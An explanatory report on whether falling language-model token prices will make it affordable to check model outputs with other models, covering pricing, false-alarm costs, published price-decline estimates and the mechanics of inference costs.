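# Will falling language-model prices make it affordable to check outputs with language models?

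## The claim and what it assumes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, code or mathematics by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its output can be wrong in ways that readers miss. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of citation-checking software, reports that the company GPTZero checked all 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 53 with made-up references that the peer reviewers had missed. One remedy is to ask a language model to look for errors in the output. A model that does this is a checker, also called a "verifier" or "judge" in research papers. The model or person whose work it checks is the writer.

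Every check costs money, but many people expect that cost to stop mattering because language-model prices have been falling several-fold a year. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing which models have confirmed that the facts are accurate and the argument consistent. Mathematicians and programmers already check their work with proof-checking software and automated tests, and Cunningham expects the habit to spread to other knowledge work as models get better at verifying.

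The prediction concerns cases where someone would check an output if checking were free but does not at today's price. Falling prices remove only this cost barrier.

### How providers charge for a check

A company trains a model once, at great expense, and then runs it for customers. Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference. Customers pay for inference on each request, at a price set per token, which is a fragment of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, so a 1,000-word article is about 1,330 tokens.

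Providers quote one price per million input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher price per million output tokens, which it writes. OpenAI bills a request by multiplying each token count by its rate and adding the results, with a reduced rate for input that the system has recently stored. Many current models also write reasoning tokens, working notes towards an answer that the customer does not see but pays for as output.

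Language-model prices vary widely. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list shows GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. OpenAI's cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 and $0.50 according to CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, one eightieth of the Astra price. Anthropic's range is narrower. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 and $5 according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). The company's top general model costs $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Both companies offer half-price batch processing for work that can wait.

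Suppose a checker reads a 1,000-word article plus brief instructions, 1,500 tokens in all, and writes a 500-token verdict. The reading costs 1.2 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra and the verdict costs 2 cents. If the model first writes 10,000 reasoning tokens, the total rises from 3.2 cents to about 43 cents. The same check with reasoning costs about half a cent on GPT-6 Luna. That much reasoning is within the range OpenAI tells developers to expect, which runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens depending on the problem. OpenAI also warns that a model with a lower price per token can cost more per task, because models differ in how many tokens they write.

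### The four premises

The expectation that falling prices will make checking affordable rests on four premises:

1. The price of a fixed level of ability keeps falling several-fold a year.
2. The ability a checker needs stays fixed, or rises more slowly than prices fall.
3. The tokens each check uses, and the number of outputs to check, do not grow as fast as prices fall.
4. Calls to models are the main cost of checking, rather than people's time or false alarms, which are correct outputs that a checker flags as wrong.

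The price of a fixed level of ability is the lowest price, at a given date, of any model that reaches a set score on a set test. This price has fallen, but the cost of using the best model available has often risen in the same years. A firm that buys the cheapest model that matches last year's checker therefore benefits from the falling price, while a firm that moves to the newest model every year may save nothing.

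Whether last year's checker is still good enough depends on the model whose output it checks. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 341 citations that ChatGPT had produced, about half of them false. It caught 94% of the false ones from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4, the stronger model. They attribute this to stronger models inventing fewer works outright and more often garbling the details of real ones, which is harder to spot. The sample is small and both GPT models are old. But if this pattern holds and errors get subtler as models improve, checkers will have to improve too, and the price of a fixed level of ability will no longer be the one that matters.

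Better checking can use more tokens. Checkers catch more errors when they can look things up, but in the same experiments this multiplied the estimated cost per citation by 2.2 to 4.4. The number of outputs to check is also likely to grow, because lower prices make text cheaper to generate as well as to check.

The premise that model calls are the main cost of checking gets the least attention, perhaps because token prices are easier to look up than reviewers' hours. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model on the opposite premise. In this model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially with computing power, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. Cheaper models then make the problem worse, because they multiply output without increasing the capacity to verify it. The argument is theoretical, and much of its conclusion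 follows from defining the cost to verify as a human cost. People who expect cheap checking argue that models can take over the verifying. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because the checker and the writer share blind spots. Experiments are needed to determine how far they share them.

Some questions also can't be answered by reading alone. Cunningham separates properties that a reader can judge from the document itself from properties that depend on facts outside it, such as whether a medical finding holds up. A model can cheaply check that a paper's tables add up, but finding out whether the treatment works may require another trial, and token prices have little effect on what a trial costs.

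### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published *Design Sketches* in December 2025. The piece proposes several tools to help people judge what to trust, and contains some of the clearest published arithmetic on what checking everyday reading would cost.

One proposal would extend community notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts on the social network X, to the whole internet. Forethought guesses that a model would write about 1,000 output tokens per post to decide whether a note is necessary, work out what it should say and draft it. With a high-quality model, that would cost between $0.01 and $0.10 per post. Forethought calls the token figure very rough and says 100 is probably too low and 10,000 probably too high. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, a difference as large as several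 years of price decline.

Another proposal would annotate everything a person reads, as they read it, marking unsupported claims and manipulative phrasing. Here Forethought assumes two minutes per page and 20 sentences to a page, so an hour's reading is 30 pages or 600 sentences. Each sentence gets five model calls of 1,000 tokens each:

600 sentences × 5 calls × 1,000 tokens = 3,000,000 tokens

Forethought estimates that the hour would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. It adds that five calls per sentence is probably excessive.

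Late-2026 list prices give similar figures. Forethought does not split the 3 million tokens into input and output, so the last column gives a range, from counting them all as input to counting them all as output.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One note (1,000 output tokens) | One hour of annotation (3 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0005 | $0.30–$1.50 |
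| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.005 | $3–$15 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.01 | $6–$30 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.04 | $24–$120 |

These calculations include only token costs. A note that corrects a factual claim usually also requires a web search, for which OpenAI charges one cent on top of the tokens. A single search costs twenty times as much as writing the note with GPT-6 Luna. For the cheapest models, further cuts in token prices would therefore barely reduce the cost of a note that requires a search.

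Forethought reaches opposite verdicts on the two tools, mostly because of who shares the cost. If one organisation writes a 4-cent note on a post and shows it to all 5,000 readers, the total cost is 4 cents, compared with $200 if each reader's own software writes a separate note. Annotating 30 pages costs $120, and Forethought calls always-on use prohibitively expensive for most people. But a publisher that annotates those pages once for 10,000 readers pays 1.2 cents per reader.

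By the end of 2025, prices were already low enough that cost was mostly no longer a barrier to checking widely read documents, because many readers can share the cost of each check. Forethought thinks the obstacles to universal notes are now more social than technical, namely whether platforms adopt them and whether readers trust them. But much of what language models write has only one reader, such as an answer to one person's question or a change to one company's code. Nobody else shares the cost of checking those outputs, so whether it is affordable does depend on prices.

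### How long a price gap takes to close

If a check costs more than someone will pay, and its cost falls by a constant factor each year, the wait is easy to work out. After t years the cost is today's cost divided by the decline factor t times over. Setting that equal to the affordable cost and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(cost now / affordable cost) / ln(decline factor)

A decline factor of 10 means the price a year from now is a tenth of today's. For a reader who would pay 10 cents for an hour of annotation, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $120, is 1,200 times too expensive, and GPT-6 Luna, at $1.50, is 15 times too expensive. The table shows how many years prices would take to fall 15-fold, 100-fold and 1,200-fold at three hypothetical rates of decline.

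| Decline factor per year | 15-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 1,200-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 1.7 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 13.4 |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the gap, so going from a 100-fold to a 1,200-fold gap adds only about a year at the fastest rate. The decline factor matters much more. All three rates would count as rapid progress in most industries, yet the wait for a 100-fold gap ranges from two years to almost nine. A forecast of affordable checking is therefore no more reliable than its estimate of the rate, and measured rates vary with the test and the period.

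The same formula can account for growth in token use. If the price per token falls threefold a year but each check uses twice as many tokens every year, the cost of a check falls only 1.5-fold a year, and a 100-fold gap takes 11.4 years to close instead of 4.2. For an organisation with a fixed budget, the number of outputs also matters. If that number grows by half each year, the total bill stays the same.

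### When a check is worth its price

The formula needs an affordable cost, and so far that has been whatever a reader happens to be willing to pay. For an organisation it is possible to do better. A check is worth buying if it costs less than the losses it prevents, minus the trouble it causes:

cost of check < p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·F

Here p is the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong. The detection rate d is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, and L is the loss avoided by catching one, minus the cost of correcting it. The remaining term covers correct outputs, which make up 1 − p of the total. The checker wrongly flags a fraction f of them, and each false alarm costs F to deal with, usually because a person has to look at it.

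Quality engineers have used a simpler version of this rule for decades. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes the threshold that the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), which is the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. The rule is to inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces is above that ratio, and none if it is below. The longer rule reduces to Deming's when the inspector never misses a defect and never raises a false alarm. If a check costs half a cent and accepting a wrong output costs $50, Deming's rule is to check everything when more than one output in 10,000 is wrong. On that view, cheap models make checking every output an obvious choice.

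False alarms greatly affect how much a check is worth. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs, and that each error caught saves $50 while each false alarm costs $5. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the average check prevents 80 cents of losses and wastes 49 cents of effort, so it is worth buying at any price up to 31 cents. If 1% are wrong, it prevents 40 cents of losses and wastes 49.5 cents of effort, so even a free check loses 9.5 cents. Halving the false-alarm rate would make that check worth about 15 cents. At the original false-alarm rate, a free check breaks even when about 1.2% of outputs are wrong, which is more than a hundred times Deming's threshold.

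The affordable cost can change while one waits for prices to fall, which also affects the waiting time. If writers make fewer errors each year and everything else stays the same, each check will catch fewer errors on average, so the affordable cost will fall. It can also rise, because people give better models more important work, where a missed error does more harm.

Kim and colleagues tested how well twelve language models detect fabricated citations without access to databases, and estimated from list prices that checking 1,000 citations would cost $0.17 to $5.00. Versions that could look citations up cost as much as $13.25. They take 2% as a realistic share of fabricated citations in conference submissions, so a batch of 1,000 would contain 20 fabricated and 980 genuine ones. At the rates they measured, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 158 genuine citations,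 for $3.00. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public, so that any provider can run it), would also catch 18, for $0.25, but would wrongly flag 688. The cheaper model saves $2.75 but raises 530 more false alarms, so it saves money overall only if dismissing each one costs less than about half a cent.

If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and needs two minutes per false alarm, each false alarm costs $1. The Sonnet check then pays for itself if catching a fabricated citation is worth more than about $8.80. If Anthropic gave the model away, that threshold would drop to about $8.60. With DeepSeek, the threshold is about $38. Kim and colleagues conclude that "cheap inference does not make deployment cheap." The smaller open-weight models in their study flagged more than 95% of all entries, so a reviewer would still have to check nearly everything by hand.

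The exact rates deserve some caution because rewording the instructions alone shifted a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, and most of the fabricated citations were synthetic. Better design may also reduce false alarms. In the same study, a rule-based program looked up each citation first and passed only the doubtful ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together they caught 99% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine citations. The team treats this result as an upper bound because it built the program alongside the test.

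The problem extends beyond citations. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested whether models can find errors in financial statements. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100% across 14 runs, and seven runs flagged all 43 clean statements. A checker that flags everything catches every error but is useless. With the $50 and $5 figures above and a 2% error rate, it would lose $3.90 per check on average, even if the checks were free. The models' arithmetic was usually right, but they mistook real discrepancies in simplified statements for accounting errors, which suggests that the test materials and instructions were partly at fault.

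An organisation can also choose among several checkers. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) treats this as a routing problem, in which a program picks a cheaper or more expensive checker for each output and can fall back on the most expensive one, which is always correct. The user sets limits on wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs, and the program tries to stay within both at the lowest cost. This is useful when nobody can put a dollar figure on a missed error.

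False alarms cost far less when no person has to handle them. If the writer is itself a language model, a program can discard a flagged answer and request another until the checker accepts one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) studies this arrangement and measures the gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all the writer's answers that are correct. Suppose the writer is wrong 2% of the time and the checker, as in the example, catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. Repeated sampling would then cut the error rate to about 0.45%. A false alarm costs only the price of another answer. If that price is 5 cents, the most a check is worth rises from 31 cents to about 80 cents at a 2% error rate, and from below zero to about 40 cents at 1%. Model calls are the main cost in this arrangement, so this is where a fall in their price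 does most to make checking affordable.

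## How fast the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen

Studies of this price share a method. The researchers pick a benchmark, which is a standard test for language models, and a score on it. They find the cheapest model that reached the score at each date, then fit an exponential curve to the prices. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line:

ln P(t) = ln P(0) − t · ln D

P(t) is the lowest price after t years, and D is the decline factor, so a steeper line means a larger D.

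Epoch AI, a research organisation, published prices of this kind in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). One of its series uses GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023, compared with about 25% for guessing. The table shows the cheapest model that scored at least 33% at each later date.

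| Date | Cheapest model scoring 33% or more | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

From the first row to the last, the price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year for the same series because its fitted line starts above the first price and ends below the last. With only six prices, the estimate depends heavily on the method. The price also fell unevenly, dropping more than 100-fold between November 2023 and May 2024 and then hardly moving for seven months.

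### Estimates from token prices

The best-known early estimate, *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It tracked the price of models that reached a fixed score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only publicly available model that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached the same score for $0.06 per million tokens, a 1,000-fold fall, or 10-fold a year. The price for a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year.

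Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks and several scores on each, and found that prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 per year. The highest factor is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond and is based on only four models. The lowest price for that score fell about 60-fold between May and December 2024, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the factor of 900 assumes that the fitted trend continues for a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were all recent and might not persist.

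An early analysis from MIT shows how much the estimated rate of decline can depend on the method. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected token prices in mid-2025 and grouped open-weight models by their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The price of the cheapest model in each group fell 7- to 28-fold a year, but a single regression on all the open-weight models with middling scores gave a decline of only 3- to 4-fold a year. They also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, which favours checks that read a long document and return a short verdict over checks that reason at length.

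### Estimates from the cost of a whole task

Token prices don't reflect differences in how many tokens models use on the same job, so the MIT team switched to pricing complete runs of a benchmark. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on the test by the lowest input and output prices in archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025.

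They did this for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in published software. The GPQA Diamond data contain 138 prices for 93 models. For each benchmark the team fitted this regression:

ln(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ · t + error

Here s is the share of questions the model gets right and t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the cost changes among models with equal scores, and the decline factor is e^(−β₂). The transformation of s stretches the scale near the top because each extra point costs more as scores approach 100%. Going from 90% to 95% therefore counts for almost twice as much as going from 50% to 60%.

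The main results leave out any model that an earlier model beat on both score and price, since a careful buyer would have no reason to choose it. The remaining models, labeled "record-setting models" in the table, form the price-performance frontier.

| Benchmark | Models included | Decline factor per year | 90% interval | Prices in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setting | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 53 |
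| GPQA Diamond | Record-setting, open-weight | 4.6 | 2.2–9.6 | 35 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 3.8 | 2.1–6.8 | 135 |
| GPQA Diamond | All open-weight | 1.2 | 0.6–2.4 | 72 |
| Mock AIME | Record-setting | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 42 |
| Mock AIME | Record-setting, open-weight | 4.7 | 1.9–11.3 | 30 |
| Mock AIME | All | 7.0 | 3.7–13.2 | 109 |
| Mock AIME | All open-weight | 2.7 | 1.4–5.2 | 55 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setting | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | 13 |
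| SWE-bench Verified | All | 1.6 | 0.4–6.9 | 21 |

The team summarizes this as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year, and credits about 3-fold of it to better algorithms. The intervals are wide. Across the GPQA Diamond interval, a check that costs 100 times too much would become affordable in anywhere from a little under two years to a little over five. For SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to ordinary paid work, the interval includes a rise in prices.

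*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the open-weight results to estimate technical progress, but calls them less than ideal because they cover two benchmarks, few models and a short period. It still gives inference prices half the weight in its estimate.

Decline factors are lower when the sample includes every model, so the headline rate applies to buyers who keep switching to whichever model currently offers the best deal. Staying with the same model saves very little, because companies seldom cut the price of a proprietary model after release. Gundlach and colleagues found one case in their data. A firm that runs a checker also has to measure the new model's detection rate and false alarms each time it switches, which takes staff time that does not get cheaper as token prices fall.

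*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of one correct answer, rather than the cost of a benchmark run, by dividing the cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds 40% of the time, a correct answer costs 5 cents on average. The paper uses a human expert's fee instead if that would be cheaper or if no model can solve the problem.

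Across ten models, with releases tracked from May 2024 to February 2025, this cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME. At those rates, it would fall by factors of 24.5 and 3.2 a year. But the curve that Erol and colleagues fitted levels off at a floor, and the rates apply only to the part of the cost above it. On simpler arithmetic and on knowledge questions, including GPQA Diamond, the cost typically dropped with the first few models and then stayed flat.

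The formula also leaves out the cost of recognising a correct answer, because it counts only the attempts up to the first success. This doesn't matter on a mathematics test with an answer key. But a checker usually works where there is no key, so nobody would know when rerunning it had produced the right verdict.

Some of the fastest price declines have been on programming tests. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, which is a fall by a factor of about 65 a year. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises, the cost halved every 2.4, 1.4 or 1.0 months (a factor of about 31, 365 or 3,200 a year), depending on whether the fitted line minimises errors in cost, in both cost and time, or in time alone. The Aider data cover little more than a year, which is too short to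 choose between these estimates.

### The 2026 estimates

Reasoning models often improve by writing more tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this would keep the cost per use high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of a given level of ability still falls quickly. Its main example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting needed about 5 million.

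GPT-5.2's price per token was nearly three times as high, but the cost of the task fell roughly 3-fold in those eight months, equivalent to about 5-fold a year. Token prices can therefore understate a fall in the cost of a task as well as overstate it. Epoch AI puts the general trend at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year, but says in a footnote that its 2025 estimate is weak evidence because it does not account for reasoning models.

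*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026) covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that the cost of a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), summarizing the results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give annual declines of 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. Coarser data suggest that the average rate of decline has held since late 2021.

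Their most striking example also comes from GPQA Diamond, on which a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% in early 2025 at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 analysis by the scientific software consultancy CatalystNeuro, uses a different set of measured task costs. It finds that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and that the decline is accelerating.

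### Newly reached scores get cheaper fastest

The rate at which prices fall varies with the level of ability and how long ago models reached it, which matters for checking. When Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA Diamond into bands by score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Roodman and Bye find something similar by following each score over time. Its price falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

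Competitors' models, or the same company's cheaper ones, seem to catch up with flagship models quickly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the cheapest tier of models now matches the flagship models from one quarter earlier on most professional and agentic benchmarks. In agentic benchmarks, a model carries out a task in many steps.

So how fast a check gets cheaper depends on how recently models became able to do it. The price will probably fall a great deal in the next twelve months if the check needs an ability that appeared this year, but most of the fall has already happened if a three-year-old model could do it.

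The hour of annotated reading from Forethought's proposal costs up to $120 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 1,200 times what a reader with a limit of 10 cents would pay. If Astra's ability is new and its price follows Roodman and Bye's pattern, the cost of that hour would fall about 350-fold in two years and reach 10 cents in a little under three. This assumes that the rate of decline slows evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over the first two years.

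But a model that can do harder work can also do easier work, so the price of a high score cannot fall below the price of a lower one. Once the two prices are equal, the price of the high score can fall no faster than the price of the lower one. GPT-6 Luna does the same annotation, less well, for up to $1.50, which is 15 times the target of 10 cents. If prices fell 4.7-fold a year, Luna's level of ability would reach that target in about 21 months. At the 1.7-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for their lowest band, it would take five years, and Astra's level could not get there sooner. The steep early fall is therefore a poor guide to when very cheap checking will arrive, which depends mostly on how fast prices fall at the bottom of the market.

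### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates are hard to compare directly because they cover different periods and put a price on different things.

| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Decline factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 2021–2024 | Tokens, cheapest model | 10 |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 2021–2025 | Tokens, cheapest model | 9–900 |
| Erol and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Correct answers, cheapest model or expert | 3.2 and 24.5 |
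| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Benchmark runs, record-setting models | 4.7–11.7 |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023–2026 | Test questions, cheapest model | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are so far below the top of Epoch AI's 2025 range. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They base each estimate on nearly ten times as many models. Their data also begin in April 2024, after an early period when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

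In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 75-fold between March 2023 and March 2024, but only about 4-fold over the rest of 2024. A study that began in spring 2024 would have missed most of the fall.

The measured rate of decline depends on the choice of models at least as much as on the period. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) builds a price index from 21,024 listed token prices, covering 3,208 models and 86 providers. Zhu estimates each model's quality from its scores on many benchmarks, then tracks how prices change at constant quality across the market, not only for the cheapest model. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.1 each year.

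Zhu tracked each model's own price, as statistical agencies do for software, and found that prices fell only about 10% a year. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell.

Zhu's figures and Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure can both be right. A buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model on the market can get close to the faster rate of decline, but the average offer improves much more slowly. A company that runs thousands of checks a day has good reason to keep looking for cheaper models, while a small firm whose checker comes bundled with other software may see little of the decline.

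### What benchmark prices leave out

All of these estimates use benchmark scores to measure ability, but scores can rise for reasons other than greater ability. Benchmark questions circulate online and can end up in training data, a problem called contamination. Developers may also train for a well-known test on purpose, as Appenzeller points out for MMLU. A cheap new model can then match an expensive old one on the test but not on other tasks, which makes the price of ability appear to fall faster than it does.

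Zhu tested the effect of contamination by removing the benchmarks that an audit had flagged for it. The ranking of the models barely changed, but the annual decline shrank by 0.49 log points, about two thirds of the total, which leaves a decline factor of about 1.3. This result comes from one index, and removing benchmarks also removes information about quality. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any decline factor that depends on old, public tests.

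Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs, is one way cheap models catch up, and it raises a related doubt. Epoch AI says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured price declines may partly be an artefact. Brittleness is a particular worry in a checker, which has to catch errors that nobody anticipated. Epoch AI also expects that below some size a model cannot be a capable general agent, however well a developer distils it. Roodman and Bye describe their own numbers as reasonably representative but not exact.

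The largest gap in these studies is that none measures the price of checking. They cover the prices of answering mathematics and science questions, completing programming tasks and making moves in games. Mira, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary, made this objection, arguing that finished work also needs retries, a verifier and a person who signs it off. Mira expects the combined cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Neither Mira nor anyone on the other side offers data.

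A price series for checking would be harder to build than one for answering questions. It would have to fix both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because if it fixed only the detection rate, the cheapest model could qualify by flagging everything. The series would also need errors that developers could not have trained on.

The citation test by Kim and colleagues could be a starting point. It reports the cost, detection rate and false-alarm rate of twelve models, but only at a single date. Rerunning it each year on the same kinds of fabricated citation would show how fast the price of a fixed quality of checking falls. Adding citations written by each year's new models would show whether that quality is still good enough.

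## Why prices fall and whether the causes can last

A company that sells access to a language model runs it on specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which it rents or owns. The cost of a token is the price of a chip-hour divided by the number of tokens the chip serves in that hour:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × price of a chip-hour / (3,600 × tokens per second)

If a chip costs $3 an hour and generates 2,500 tokens a second, it produces 9 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $0.33 per million. If it sits idle half the time, the cost rises to about $0.67 per million. The customer's price also has to cover staff, the training of the model and any profit.

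A provider's cost per token falls when chip-hours get cheaper or each chip serves more tokens. Prices can also fall for a while if the provider accepts a smaller profit. How long prices can keep falling depends on how much of the decline comes from each cause.

### Getting more tokens out of a chip

A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model from memory for each token. Reading a prompt is much cheaper because the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, says this is why Anthropic charged five times as much for output as for input on Opus, and OpenAI charged six times as much on Sol and Luna.

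Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, and each takes up one byte. A chip that reads 3.5 terabytes a second can read the whole model 50 times a second. If it serves one customer at a time, it writes 50 tokens a second and a million tokens cost $16.67. Providers lower this cost by batching, which means reading each parameter once and using it for many customers' requests. With 50 requests in a batch, the same chip writes 2,500 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost $0.33.

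Memory and waiting time limit the size of a batch. The chip keeps a working memory for each request, which grows with the length of the text, so fewer long documents fit in a batch. Larger batches also make each customer wait longer. Providers can more easily schedule requests that aren't urgent for times when chips would otherwise be idle, which helps explain the half-price batch rates that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. Many checks aren't urgent, such as checking a paper's citations before publication.

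Four other techniques raise the number of tokens per second. The table applies each separately to the 33-cent example, with assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Technique | Assumption | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 4 bits per parameter instead of 8 | 5,000 | $0.17 |
| Speculative decoding | 2.5 times as many tokens, after the cost of drafting | 6,250 | $0.13 |
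| Mixture of experts | One eighth of the arithmetic per token | up to 20,000 | $0.04 |
| Distillation | A model one tenth the size | 25,000 | $0.03 |

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, so the chip has less data to read. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. The technique also has a hard limit, because developers who already use 4 bits can halve the size only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

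In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass, whereas writing them would take it several. The large model keeps the tokens that match what it would have written and discards the rest. This makes tokens cheaper but no more accurate, because the large model checks only for that match. The technique helps less with large batches, which already use most of the chip's capacity for arithmetic.

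A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This cuts the arithmetic but reduces memory reads by less, because the requests in a large batch together use nearly all the experts, so the chip still has to read almost the whole model. Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and found that mixture-of-experts models were the best value at moderate and high cost. "Dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, were cheaper at the lowest levels of accuracy. The comparison is only suggestive, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer. If the pattern holds, this design does little to lower the price of simple checks that a small dense model can do.

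Distillation gives the largest saving in the table but also carries the largest risk, because heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle.

If the four savings multiplied, they would cut the cost 400-fold, to less than a tenth of a cent per million tokens. Providers shouldn't expect a reduction that large, because the techniques partly exploit the same spare capacity, and those that change the model can make it somewhat less accurate.

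### What a check costs to run

Another technique, caching, is particularly important for checking. When several requests begin with the same text, the provider can store the results of processing it and reuse them. Providers often charge about a tenth of the normal input price for cached text.

Caching seems to greatly reduce what businesses pay. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, found that its customers paid an average of $0.40 per million tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 in April 2026. The list price is $1 for input and $5 for output, so an average below $1 is possible only with discounts. If 80% of tokens were cached input, 16% new input and 4% output, the average would be $0.44.

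Checkers and writers use very different proportions of input and output tokens. The next table compares their costs for a 10,000-token document, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| Job | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the document | 500 | 10,000 | $0.15 |
| Check it and give a short verdict | 10,000 | 300 | $0.035 |
| Same check, with the input cached | 10,000 | 300 | $0.0075 |
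| Check it after 10,000 reasoning tokens | 10,000 | 10,300 | $0.18 |

A short check costs less than a quarter as much as writing the document, and a cached check costs about a twentieth as much. But once the checker writes about 7,800 reasoning tokens, the check costs as much as writing the document.

The full input price applies the first time a model reads a document. Caching lowers the cost when an organisation asks several questions about the same document, such as whether the citations are real and whether the tables add up. Five questions would cost about 17 cents without caching and 6.5 cents with it. Caching can also lower the cost when a model checks its own work in the same conversation, because it has already processed the text, but it is likely to miss the same errors it missed while writing.

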